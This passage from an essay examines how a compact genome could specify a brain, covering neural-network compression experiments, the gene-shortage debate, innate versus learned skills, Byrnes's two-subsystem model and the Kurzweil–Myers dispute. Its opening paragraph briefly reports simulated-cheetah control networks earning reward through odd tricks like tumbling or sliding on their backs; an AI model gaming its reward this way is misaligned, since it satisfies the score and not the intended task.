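The network controlling a simulated cheetah, which had to run as fast as possible, was harder to compress, partly because it had only 6,092 parameters. Uncompressed networks often found odd ways to earn the reward, such as tumbling or sliding along on the cheetah's back. Networks compressed 4.9-fold ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, these compressed networks did badly at first but adapted within several hundred attempts, much faster than uncompressed networks. In this case, the small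 genome seems to have excluded tricks that worked only under particular physical conditions.

The training procedure differs from evolution because, in every cycle, what the large network learned went straight back into the genomic network, as though parents could write their skills into their children's DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this difference and chose the procedure because it is much faster than selection. They also simulated a population whose survival depended on reading digits. Within several dozen generations, individuals born with the skill replaced those who had to learn it, but the simulation assumed that the innate skill was available from the start. The experiments show that compact genomes for these tasks exist, but not how easily natural selection could produce them.

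### What the compression ratios measure

A compression ratio depends on the size of the large network as well as on the quality of the genome, as the model by Barabási and colleagues shows. A ratio of 1,000 or more may therefore be a smaller step towards the brain's 600,000 than it sounds.

In that model, each neuron expresses a few artificial genes at various levels, and a table gives the strength of the attraction between each pair of genes. If neuron *i* expresses gene *a* at level *X*_ia, and *O*_ab is the attraction between genes *a* and *b*, the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* has strength

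*W*_ij = Σ *X*_ia *O*_ab *X*_jb

added up over all pairs of genes. Barabási and colleagues never adjusted the connections directly. They adjusted the genes and attractions, generated a new set of connections from them, and tested it again.

Storing separate gene levels for every neuron saved little space. For a digit recogniser with a single layer of 7,840 connections, five genes gave just over 80% accuracy, but the description was still about half as long as a full list of the connections. Barabási and colleagues then placed the neurons on a grid and made each gene's activity fade with distance from a centre, much as chemical signals do in an embryo. This took three numbers per gene, however many neurons there were. The single-layer network again exceeded 80% accuracy, with less than 2% as many numbers as connections. A two-layer network of about 620,000 connections also exceeded 80%, with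 0.025% as many numbers as connections, which is the 4,000-fold compression they report.

Yet the two genomes were about the same length, since 2% of 7,840 and 0.025% of 620,000 are both about 155. In both cases, that many numbers were enough to build a network that recognised most handwritten digits, with similar accuracy. One genome counts as 50-fold compression and the other as 4,000-fold because the second network was much larger than it needed to be. Trained networks often have a lot of spare capacity. Shuvaev and colleagues cite earlier work that removed 90% of a network's connections with hardly any loss of accuracy. So a huge ratio may be weak evidence of how much a genome can achieve, and the genome's size relative to the difficulty of the task is more informative.

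The count also leaves out some inherited information. Shuvaev and colleagues kept the layout of each large network fixed, including the convolutional design for photographs, and compressed only the connection strengths. The convolutional design builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. In the model with genes on a grid, the arrangement of the neurons provides similar help that isn't counted. The resemblance to biology isn't essential either, since a control that built the two-layer network's connections from random patterns was about as accurate for its size.

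Barabási and colleagues also found that compression can help with learning. They tested whether networks could tell five unfamiliar written characters apart after one example of each. A network compressed tenfold got 90.5% right, compared with 89.5% for an uncompressed one and 83.2% for one compressed 1,000-fold. Only the uncompressed network got worse with prolonged training, because it fitted the training characters too closely.

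All these tasks are far simpler than most of what people do with their brains. A digit has ten possible labels, and an Atari game has a handful of moves and a running score. Each genomic network also summarised practice at the tested task or a closely related one, so the experiments are a reasonable model for skills that stay the same over many generations, such as walking or avoiding a predator. But people also do algebra and drive cars, which none of their distant ancestors practised, so no genome could have acquired those skills in this way. The experiments don't show whether a compact genome could instead specify a general ability to acquire such skills, or how large that genome would have to be.

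Zador doesn't attribute such skills to the genome either. In slides for a talk also called *Critique of Pure Learning*, he credits human success to culture, which lets people pass on knowledge without DNA. He points out that humans existed for more than 100,000 years before they began to do especially well, and he doubts that they learn much better than other apes. That last claim is debatable, since culture depends on being good at learning from others.

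### Repeated modules and grown networks

Later experiments tested more features that might let a small genome build a large brain. In June 2026, Hamidi and colleagues combined a genomic network with repeated modules. Their network receives a stream of 0s and 1s and has to output whether the number of 1s is odd among the last two digits, the last three, and so on up to the last *N*. The task gets harder as *N* grows because the network has to store more information.

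The network begins as one module of 20 to 80 neurons that handles the last two digits. Once it is more than 98% accurate, Hamidi and colleagues add a copy of the module to handle three digits, then another for four. The wiring inside each module stays the same, but the network has to learn the links from one module to the next. Copying the links too had failed in their earlier work.

With modules of 80 neurons, each link has 6,400 connections. Reaching an *N* of 40 takes 39 modules and 38 links, so learning the links directly means adjusting about 243,000 numbers. A small generating network can instead calculate the strength of each connection from the positions of the two neurons and the number of the module. It needs a few thousand numbers at most, and the total hardly grows as *N* rises. Hamidi and colleagues found that this method solved tasks of the same difficulty. With modules of fewer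 than 60 neurons, the connections it generated also withstood random disturbance better than those learned directly.

The generated links were similar across modules but not identical. The correlation between the links of different modules was 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for links learned directly. Three to seven simple patterns were enough to reproduce a generated link with 90% accuracy, whereas a random table of 80 rows needs about 40. This resembles the repeated cortical circuit, whose copies can be nearly identical but need small local differences.

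The generating network stores a short list of learned numbers for each neuron position in a module. This takes little storage when thousands of neurons share 80 positions, but a genome couldn't store such a list for every neuron in a brain. Shuvaev and colleagues avoid storing these lists by giving each neuron a fixed binary label. The label's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so 10^11 neurons would need labels of 37 digits. Hamidi and colleagues also trained their generator by gradient descent, and their networks still had to learn the connections that read out each answer, so the networks didn't start with the skill.

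*L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) comes closer to natural selection, with simulated animals that search for food and evolve through mutation and recombination. In one version the genome lists every connection, and in the other it contains rules that build the network step by step. After 1,000 generations, the best animals in the rule-based runs collected an average of 3,802 items of food, compared with 1,388 in the list-based runs. In an environment they hadn't evolved in, the advantage grew from 2.7-fold to 5.8-fold. There were only eight list-based runs, and their results varied widely, but the experiment is evidence that useful rules can evolve even when learning doesn't directly change the genome. They may even evolve more easily than a good list, perhaps because one mutation to a rule can change many connections together.

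Growing a network from rules doesn't guarantee that it can do anything. In *Structure as Computation* (2026), simulated cells divided and matured under rules modelled on development, and 85 of the 5,000 cells became neurons, with 200,400 synapses among them. Before training, this network recognised digits no better than chance. After one pass through the training images, it was usually 89% to 94% accurate. That is a modest result, because the plain single-layer network that Barabási and colleagues used as a baseline reaches 93% once trained. The genomic networks of Shuvaev and colleagues could do their task from the start because training had fitted the genome to it. In animals, selection would have to fit the genome.

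*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports an 8.4-fold advantage in competence for grown networks over randomly wired ones. But the random sample included only 65 competent networks, and its connection strengths followed a different distribution, which could account for some of the gap. The study also did not compare growth with other compact genomes, so the advantage may come from having any short set of rules rather than from growth.

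A brain has to work while it is still growing. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (November 2026) addresses this with an evolved generator that takes the neurons' positions and the stage of development and produces the wiring for that stage. The aim is a network that performs well at every age even though its connections keep changing. One compact genome then has to describe a series of related networks, each modifying the one before.

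### Inheriting a way to learn

A genome can also specify how connections change instead of what they are at birth. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, applied the bottleneck to the learning rule itself. They started from a family of rules in which a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. If *x* is the activity of the sending neuron and *y* that of the receiving neuron, the strength changes at each moment by

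*m*(*Axy* + *Bx* + *Cy* + *D*)

where *m* is a signal that turns learning up or down, much as dopamine does in the brain. The *Axy* term strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, if *A* is positive.

In the usual version of this rule, every connection has its own *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, so the genome has to hold four times as many numbers as it would need to list the connections themselves. Wang and colleagues instead gave each neuron four numbers and calculated the values for a connection by multiplying those of the two neurons it joins. For a layer that links 100 neurons to 100 others, the genome then needs 800 numbers instead of 40,000.

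Simulated agents used the learning rules in randomly generated mazes, where each agent could see only its immediate surroundings and had to find a goal whose position it didn't know. The connections that the rules changed started at random values in every new life, so an agent couldn't inherit a map. An evolutionary algorithm selected the rules by how well agents did after exploring. In the hardest mazes, agents with about 1,300 inherited numbers outperformed a standard type of memory network that had more than 20,000 and whose connections stayed fixed throughout its life.

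## Innate content or innate learning machinery

The short genomes that Wang and colleagues evolved specified only a way to learn. Real genomes must hold some content too, since many animals are born with skills. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how much content people inherit. Some believe that the human mind has hundreds of specialised parts, each with built-in knowledge of its own subject. Several critics have replied that people have too few genes for that.

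### The gene-shortage argument

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, describe the mind as a collection of "hundreds or thousands" of modules. Each module is a mental mechanism that deals with one kind of problem, such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats, and contains some knowledge of its subject that a person doesn't have to learn. Buller and Hardcastle (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Meet Developmental Neurobiology*, summarise the main argument for this view, which is that our ancestors' problems were too different for any single general method to have solved them all. For example, a good way to find food is a poor way to choose a mate.

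The biologist Paul Ehrlich named the best-known objection the "gene shortage". Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, point out that people have only about three times as many genes as fruit flies, and they find it hard to credit marriage, sonatas and hydrogen bombs to the extra ones. The philosopher David Buller made the argument more carefully in 2005. Plaisance, Reydon and Elgin (2012), in *Why the (gene) counting argument fails in the massive modularity debate*, reconstruct his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

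1. Suppose that the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of innate modules, and that each evolved separately in response to its own problem.
2. A module that evolved separately must have its own set of genes.
3. The number of genes must therefore rise with the number of modules.
4. Human beings have about 30,000 genes. Half of them help build the brain, and about a third of that half build sense organs, which leaves 10,000.
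5. That is too few for so many modules, so the supposition is probably false.

The size of the shortage depends on how many genes a module needs. Buller and Hardcastle quote Tooby and Cosmides, who wrote in 1992 that complex adaptations such as modules require "hundreds or thousands of genes". If a thousand modules each needed 100 genes and shared none, they would need 100,000 genes, ten times as many as were left over in Buller's calculation. The latest count of 19,442 protein-coding genes would leave even fewer.

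Buller also compared species, arguing that if more modules require more genes, people should have more genes than mice. The estimates he used were 30,000 to 90,000 for people and at least 80,000 for mice. By better counts, the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, roughly as many as a human, but only 302 neurons. This comparison undermines Buller's argument. People inherit something that makes a human brain more capable than a worm's, whether that is a set of modules or a better way to learn, and they do so with hardly any extra genes. The number of genes must therefore be a poor measure of how much a genome can specify about a brain.

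Buller and Hardcastle made an earlier version of Zador's counting argument, comparing 40,000 brain genes with trillions of synapses. Both arguments rule out only a genome that lists the connections one by one.

Ehrlich and Feldman have a better argument, which is that evolution could not easily change one behaviour at a time. They accept that a few genes could in principle set off a process that produces millions of behaviours, as one mountain stream can create a whole delta. But altering the stream affects every channel, and altering a gene with many effects may improve one behaviour and spoil others. This makes it harder for separate modules to evolve, but less so than they suggest, because many genes have separate enhancers for different parts of the body, as pax-6 does for the lens and the pancreas. A mutation in one enhancer can change what the gene does in one place without changing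 its other effects.

### Combinations of genes and reliable surroundings

Marcus answered Ehrlich in his book *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). As Plaisance and colleagues explain, he rejects the idea that each part of the mind needs its own genes. Genes work in combination, and the body reuses them. Thousands of genes help build an arm and thousands help build a leg, but Marcus thinks probably only a handful are specific to the arm. Evolution has still changed arms and legs separately, most obviously in bats.

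The anthropologist Edward Hagen calculated in 2005 that there are about 10^82 ways to choose 25 genes from the human genome. The genome can't use an almost unlimited number of these combinations, because it also has to record which one to use where. Picking one combination out of 10^82 takes 272 bits, or 34 bytes, so a thousand modules, each with its own combination of 25 genes, would need 34 kilobytes for these choices.

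Specifying the wiring inside each module would take more information. If a thousand modules divided up the 2 to 16 megabytes estimated for the brain's design, each would get 2 to 16 kilobytes. That could be enough for some useful wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues used a genomic network of 1,973 numbers, about 4 kilobytes at two bytes each, to generate a digit recogniser that was 94% accurate before any training. So the second premise of the gene-shortage argument is wrong, because modules can share genes and still differ. But even if the genome has room for a thousand modules, that isn't evidence that people have them.

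Tooby first replied, in 2001, by redefining "gene" as any stretch of DNA whose alteration would change development, which gives vastly more than 30,000 genes. Plaisance and colleagues object that biologists don't use the word this way, and that Tooby seems to accept Buller's assumption that a complicated mind needs many genes. Both objections are fair, but Tooby's count is close to a count of the genome's functional letters, which is a better guide to inherited information than the number of genes.

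Another reply draws on *The Second Law of Thermodynamics Is the First Law of Psychology* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2003), which argues that a fertilised egg inherits both its genes and surroundings that have stayed much the same for many generations. Space always has three dimensions, for example, and light always behaves in the same way. Selection keeps the genes that produce a working animal in those surroundings, so development comes to depend on features of the world that are reliably present and to ignore features that vary. The paper answers other critics, who doubted that anything could specify a trait in advance, but its argument also applies to the gene shortage.

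This is the same idea as treating the environment as a library. It changes what the modular view claims, because if the environment supplies most of a module's content, the module can appear in every normal child even though the child inherited little of it. Buller and Hardcastle could agree with much of that. They think specialised brain areas form because flexible brains meet the same demands in every generation, and they note that the result can look just like a module specified by genes. The remaining disagreement is over whether genes contribute anything specific to a module's subject matter.

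Buller and Hardcastle compare the brain to the immune system, in which B cells make antibodies against an enormous variety of germs without a separate gene for each antibody. It's a good comparison, but the immune system isn't purely general. People also inherit about ten toll-like receptors, which recognise molecules that many microbes share. Signals from these receptors help determine when the B cells respond. The immune system combines a flexible learner with a small stock of inherited content that directs it, and the brain could be similar.

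### Faces, first steps and snakes

Marcus notes that babies can tell a picture of a normal face from a scrambled one as soon as they are born. In a 1991 experiment, Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues moved simple drawings slowly past babies in their first hour of life. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than a blank shape or the same features rearranged. They can't have learned this from seeing faces, so it is good evidence of innate content.

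The content may be very simple. In 2002, Chiara Turati and colleagues found that newborns also prefer patterns that don't look like faces if more of the elements are in the upper half. Even a template of three dark spots on a ten-by-ten grid would take only about 20 bits to describe, though building neurons that respond to it would take more. Marcus sees newborns' abilities as a sign that the brain's fine wiring is largely innate, but this preference is too crude to support such a broad conclusion.

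People probably learn most of what they know about faces after birth. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys that never saw a face, because their carers wore welders' masks. In 2017 they reported that these monkeys hadn't developed the areas of cortex that normally respond to faces, although they had areas for other kinds of object. The monkeys also didn't look at faces more than at other things. However, Yoichi Sugita had found in 2008 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did prefer pictures of them, so the evidence on whether monkeys inherit the preference is mixed. The cortical result fits Tooby and Cosmides's point about surroundings. Nearly every infant sees faces, so genes that merely turn its eyes towards them could lead to a specialised area without specifying it in detail.

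A foal that walks within hours of birth has had little time to learn. Much of the basic rhythm of walking comes from circuits in the spinal cord, and cats with severed spinal cords can still step on a moving treadmill. Human babies have related circuits. A newborn held upright with its feet on a table makes stepping movements, and in 2011 Nadia Dominici and colleagues found that toddlers still use the same basic patterns of muscle activity. They found similar patterns in rats, cats, monkeys and guineafowl.

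Foals walk sooner than babies largely because they are born at a later stage of development. Martin Garwicz and colleagues compared 24 mammals in 2009 and found that adult brain size largely predicts when a species starts to walk, if age is counted from conception instead of birth. Humans fit the pattern. Walking is the clearest of these cases of inherited content, and it shows why the gene count is a poor guide. Four-limbed animals have reused much the same circuits for hundreds of millions of years, so humans need few new genes for them. The environment also helps, because gravity and firm ground are always there.

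Ehrlich and Feldman argue against innate fears by citing the biologist Jared Diamond's report that people in New Guinea show no sign of an inborn fear of snakes, even though a third or more of the snake species there are poisonous. They add that other primates also seem to learn the fear. That is true, but experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka around 1990 found that monkeys learn it in an odd way.

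Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory usually don't fear snakes. Cook and Mineka showed such monkeys videos of another monkey reacting with terror to a toy snake, and the viewers became afraid of toy snakes. They then edited the videos so that the monkey seemed terrified of flowers, but monkeys who watched these didn't become afraid of flowers. Similar videos taught monkeys to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. When the same images of snakes and flowers signalled food instead, monkeys learned about both at similar rates, so the flowers weren't just harder to notice.

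The monkeys therefore inherit a readiness to learn the fear rather than the fear itself. A general learning rule can't explain this, because the monkeys would then have learned to fear flowers too. The readiness also isn't a complete module that only needs time to mature, because a monkey that never sees a frightened companion usually doesn't develop the fear. The New Guinea report isn't evidence against a similar readiness in humans, because children there grow up among adults who know which snakes are dangerous.

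### What heritability measures

Studies of twins may look like a more direct way to find out how much of the mind is innate. They produce a figure called heritability, which is the share of the differences among people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. If *V*_G is the variation due to genes and *V*_E the variation due to everything else, then in the simplest model

heritability = *V*_G / (*V*_G + *V*_E)

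Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Researchers can therefore estimate a trait's heritability by subtracting the fraternal twins' correlation from the identical twins' correlation and doubling the result. If identical twins' scores on some test correlate at 0.70 and fraternal twins' at 0.45, the estimate is 50%. Ehrlich and Feldman object that identical twins also tend to have more similar surroundings, which would make the estimate too high.

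Even a perfect estimate of heritability wouldn't measure innate information. Heritability concerns only the roughly one letter in a thousand at which two copies of the genome differ, so it leaves out whatever all people inherit in common. For example, people inherit the instructions for growing five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is close to zero because most differences come from accidents. Likewise, if everyone inherited an identical snake detector, twin studies couldn't reveal it, because there would be no differences to explain.

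Heritability can also be high where there is no innate content. Ehrlich and Feldman imagine a society that treats tall people better, which makes them more outgoing. Because height is strongly heritable, being outgoing would be too, even without a gene for sociability. Heritability also depends on how much people's environments vary. If genes and environment each contribute four units of variation, heritability is 50%. If environments become more alike and contribute only one unit, it rises to 80% without any change in people's DNA.

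Ehrlich and Feldman explain most of this, but they also call the gene shortage perhaps the most important reason to doubt that genes explain much of the difference in behaviour between people. This is a related mistake, because a genetic difference can take very little information to specify. Changing one letter of a gene can be enough to cause the brain damage of untreated phenylketonuria. A small genome limits how much content people can inherit but implies almost nothing about how heritable their differences are.

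*The heritability of human values* makes the opposite inference, using heritability as evidence against Turner's view that people's values develop from simple innate signals and learning. But his view is compatible with high heritability. Children whose genes make company slightly more rewarding may grow up to value different things from other children, even though no gene specifies those values.

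### A brain that mostly learns

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, defended nearly the opposite of the modular view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He proposed that the brain learns all its important skills, and that people inherit only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout, and a small library of simple circuits.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets treated the signals as visual. The map of angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, so the two areas aren't completely interchangeable. Still, much of what makes an area visual seems to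 come from the signals it receives.

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed version of the view in *Two subsystems* (2026). He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". This learning subsystem includes the cortex, the cerebellum, the hippocampus (which is important for memory) and the striatum (which helps select actions). The steering subsystem is mainly the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small structure above it that controls hunger, body temperature and many hormones.

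Byrnes says that a subsystem of the brain "learns from scratch" if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. Such a subsystem still has innate learning rules and an innate layout, but the strengths of its connections, or whatever else it adjusts, start out random. In AI terms, the network's architecture and training method are innate, but the values of its parameters are not.

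Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that lists each state's special requirements. The subsystem contains many specific rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, which a general learner would have no reason to start with. It also sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. According to Byrnes, these signals are the main reason similar cortex learns squirrel skills in a squirrel and human skills in a person.

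The two subsystems need separate access to the senses. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a bird is diving at the mouse, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run. Byrnes argues, much as Turner does about learned concepts, that genes couldn't specify which neurons in the visual cortex to connect to that reflex. The detector is instead in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem that isn't part of the learning subsystem.

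This accounts well for faces, walking and snakes. Byrnes thinks a brainstem mechanism directs a newborn's attention to faces, and Morton and Johnson proposed something similar in 1991. The circuits for stepping are in the spinal cord and brainstem. A crude innate snake detector could explain why monkeys learn to fear snakes but not flowers. In 2013, Quan Van Le and colleagues studied two monkeys that had never seen a snake. They recorded from neurons in a part of the brain that receives signals from the superior colliculus, and many of these neurons responded more strongly to pictures of snakes than to faces or hands.

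Navigation is a harder case. Tooby and colleagues describe voles that grew up in cages 4,000 times smaller than their natural range. As adults, they found their way as well as their wild-caught parents, and males had the same advantage over females as in the wild. Navigation depends heavily on the hippocampus, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. But the voles had some practice moving around their cages, so perhaps they inherited a good way to learn maps, as indigo buntings inherit a way to find north.

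Recordings from young rats suggest that some parts of the system work before the animal has explored anything. When pups first leave the nest, the neurons that signal which way the head is pointing already behave much as they do in adults. But this signal appears to start in the brainstem and hypothalamus, so it may support Byrnes's division.

Learning can also begin before there is anything to see. Buller and Hardcastle describe spontaneous bursts of activity in the developing eye. If researchers block these bursts, a relay station between the eye and the cortex doesn't form its normal layers. Genes help produce the activity that shapes this wiring, so the resulting connections are both learned and innate. A newborn's cortex could contain a fair amount of useful structure without any experience of the world, so it is too strong to say that learning starts "from scratch" at birth.

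The 90% figure is a share of volume, which is a poor measure of inherited information because repeated circuits take up space but need few extra instructions. The steering subsystem could therefore make up less than a tenth of the brain but account for more than half of the DNA that specifies the brain. Byrnes instead uses volume to suggest that intelligence depends on having a large learning subsystem. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

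### Cell types in the brainstem and cortex

In an essay for Asterisk magazine, Marblestone argues that if the steering subsystem consists of many special-purpose circuits while the learning subsystem repeats a few general ones, the steering subsystem should have more cell types for its size. Recent surveys of the brain make it possible to check this prediction.

In 2023, Kimberly Siletti of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues published the first survey of cell types across the whole adult human brain. They took tissue from about 100 places in the brains of three donors and measured which genes were active in more than three million cell nuclei. Software grouped the nuclei by similarity into 461 clusters, which divide further into 3,313 subclusters, according to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that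 the brainstem and hypothalamus had many more types of neuron than the cortex, which Siletti said had surprised the team a little.

Most types of interneuron, which mainly quieten nearby neurons, occurred in every part of the cortex that the team sampled and looked almost identical from one part to the next. Excitatory neurons, which include those that carry signals to other areas, varied more, and the main visual area had some distinctive types. This is roughly what one would expect if the cortex repeats a basic circuit with local adjustments.

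Mice show a similar contrast. Fei Chen and colleagues, in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), found "remarkably high" diversity in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. Marblestone cites their result as a sign that much of evolution's innovation occurred in the steering subsystem.

But the ranking depends on the measure. A separate study, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain* (2023), counted how many genes differed in activity between each pair of clusters. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had more clusters than the cortex and cerebellum, but their clusters differed less from one another. The types in the brainstem also occupied smaller areas, so a single area of cortex contained more types than many individual cell groups in the brainstem. The brainstem's diversity comes from having many small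 parts that differ from one another, which does suit a collection of special-purpose circuits.

Those circuits may have nothing to do with steering what the cortex learns. The brainstem and hypothalamus also control breathing, heart rate and hormones, and those jobs alone would probably require many cell types. Popular Science's *New human brain atlas is the most detailed one we've seen yet* links one large group in Siletti's survey, the "splatter" neurons, with both innate behaviours and bodily functions. These neurons come from most regions of the brain.

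A count of cell types also isn't a measure of information. Chen and colleagues found that identifying most mouse clusters takes at least three marker genes. Choosing three genes out of 20,000 takes about 40 bits, so if three were enough to identify each of the 3,313 human subclusters, labels for all of them would fit into 17 kilobytes. The instructions for connecting the cells could take much more, but we can't tell how much from the number of types.

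The surveys moderately support Byrnes's claim that the brainstem and hypothalamus contain a lot of specialised inherited machinery. They are much weaker evidence that the cortex starts out without content. In the model by Barabási and colleagues, a few genes whose activity decreased gradually across a grid were enough to build a network that recognised most digits. Neurons of a single type could likewise have detailed innate wiring if their connections depended on their position.

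### How an innate reward can refer to a learned concept

People want things that no brainstem circuit could detect, such as a good reputation or freedom from debt. If these concepts form in the learning subsystem, and in different neurons in different people, it is unclear how the genome could attach rewards to them.

Turner compares the problem to locating the concept of a tree in a trained artificial network, which researchers find hard. He infers that genes can't directly build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear. He thinks they can't directly build in many other values and biases either.

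One reader suggested that the genome could get around this by encoding a few compressed examples of trees, and the developed brain could then search for the neuron that responds to them most strongly. The reader meant this only as an aid to intuition. A more plausible mechanism might search gradually, through learning, and Byrnes has proposed one. He thinks the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem.

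Marblestone uses laughter as an example. Many biologists think laughter evolved to signal that a fight or chase is only play. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects a mild threat, such as a poke in the ribs, but has good reason to think it is safe. Experiments on tickled rats have located circuits of this kind. The laughter circuit can respond to touch and sudden movement, but it has no access to the concept of a joke.

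A Thought Assessor for laughter would start with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Suppose neuron *i* has activity *x*_i and its connection to the assessor has strength *w*_i. In a simple textbook version of such a circuit, the prediction is

*p* = Σ *w*_i *x*_i

The innate circuit then supplies the right answer, *r*, which is 1 if it triggered laughter and 0 if it didn't. Each connection changes by

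*η*(*r* − *p*)*x*_i

where *η* sets the speed of learning.

For example, a baby whose father plays peekaboo might have a neuron that has come to respond when he lifts a blanket in front of his face. If this neuron is the only active input, with *x* equal to 1 and *η* equal to 0.2, its connection grows from 0 to 0.2 after one round that ends in laughter, to 0.36 after two, and to 0.89 after ten. A neuron that responds to the ceiling lamp is also active during the game, but its connection stays weak because it remains active for hours afterwards without laughter. The rule therefore strengthens the useful neuron's connection without any information about where that neuron is.

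The assessor soon predicts laughter when the father reaches for the blanket. If the steering subsystem triggers laughter in response to a strong prediction, the baby will start laughing before the game begins. As the child grows, the learning subsystem forms more abstract concepts of threat and safety, such as an insult from a friend who doesn't mean it. These concepts become inputs to the same assessor, so the child can laugh at teasing, and later at a joke, when nobody is touching or chasing anyone. Marblestone suggests that laughter also acts as a training signal for the learning subsystem, helping it classify situations as playful or friendly.

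A prediction that causes the reaction it predicts would always appear correct, so the innate circuit must sometimes be able to overrule it. If a friend's shove turns out to be a real attack, the pain has to stop the laughter and correct the assessor. The mechanism therefore works best where people regularly encounter the innate trigger. People can't learn to fear death by experiencing it, so the fear would have to develop from predictions of other things, such as pain, falling or the loss of a parent. This agrees with Turner's conclusion that genes don't specify the fear directly, and suggests how so many people could still acquire it.

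Songbirds provide some evidence that the brain can calculate rewards from learned material. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond according to how close each note comes to the memorised version. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals fade and it sings its current version. The bird can't have inherited the song it memorised, but an innate drive rewards it for matching that song. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre. This arrangement would suit a brain with many assessors that each receive their own training signal.

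Neither case shows that human social feelings work this way. Marblestone acknowledges that Byrnes's proposal isn't fully worked out as biology or as an algorithm, and he thinks a serious test would require large brain-mapping projects that take years.

The proposal wouldn't need much of the genome. One commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes per line, 10,000 lines would take up 250 kilobytes. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds to thousands of assessors with matching innate signals. Even if each of 1,000 signals needed a kilobyte of instructions, the total would be one megabyte. That would leave at least half of the 2 to 16 megabytes estimated for the brain's design to specify the layout of the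 rest of the brain and how it learns.

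## From a small genome to a simple algorithm

If a few megabytes of DNA can specify the brain's layout, its rewards and the way it learns, a computer program of about that size might be able to do the same job. Several people have used this idea to argue that human-level AI is easier to build than the brain's 100 trillion connections suggest. The argument has four steps:

1. The brain's inherited design takes up at most some megabytes.
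2. That design, together with an ordinary upbringing, is enough for general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn almost any subject or task that people can learn.
3. A computer program of roughly that size would therefore be enough too, if it received similar experience.
4. Engineers can write programs of that size, so somebody may find the right one fairly soon.

The first step agrees with the estimate of 2 to 16 megabytes for the brain's design, and ordinary adults are evidence for the second step. The move from DNA to computer code is less certain, and the conclusion that people will find the code soon is the weakest part of the argument.

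### Kurzweil's million lines of code

Kurzweil equated the brain's 25 megabytes of genetic information with a million lines of code to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines. In his essay for Edge, he explained that so little DNA could lead to so many connections because the genome specifies processes that start out random and then organise themselves. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he said the design was about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, and he expected people to understand the methods behind human intelligence within a couple of decades.

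In 2010, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski endorsed Ray Kurzweil's estimate that a million lines of code could simulate the brain, and the biologist P. Z. Myers attacked both men. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers called the claim that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". He described the genome as data and development as the program. He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and the logic that controls them, while the brain emerges from billions of cells responding to each other and to their surroundings.

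One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth. He calculates that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. That isn't a fair use of Kurzweil's figure, because the savings come mostly from repeated DNA, and the RHEB gene would keep most of its 138 bytes. But whatever the compressed size, nobody could tell from the sequence what RHEB does. Biologists had to find out by experiment that it activates one group of proteins and inhibits another.

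Working out the brain's design from the DNA would therefore be extremely hard. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed this. He wanted to learn how the brain works by studying brains, and he had mentioned the genome only to show that the design wasn't hopelessly complex.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered with a comparison to an Intel chip. A chip's transistor count doesn't measure how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it, and a perfect copy of the chip doesn't come with the games. This is a good objection to the claim that the genome limits the complexity of an adult mind. It is weaker against the argument about AI, because engineers would have to write only the part that learns and can supply the experience as training data.

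The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), took a position between Kurzweil and Myers but closer to Myers. Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment, and Novella replied that no brain exists before that interaction. The visual areas need sight to organise themselves, and the system that combines images from the two eyes needs two working eyes. If he is right, a program modelled on the brain's design would have to be able to organise itself in the same way, and its builders would have to give it suitable input, but neither requirement makes the design longer.

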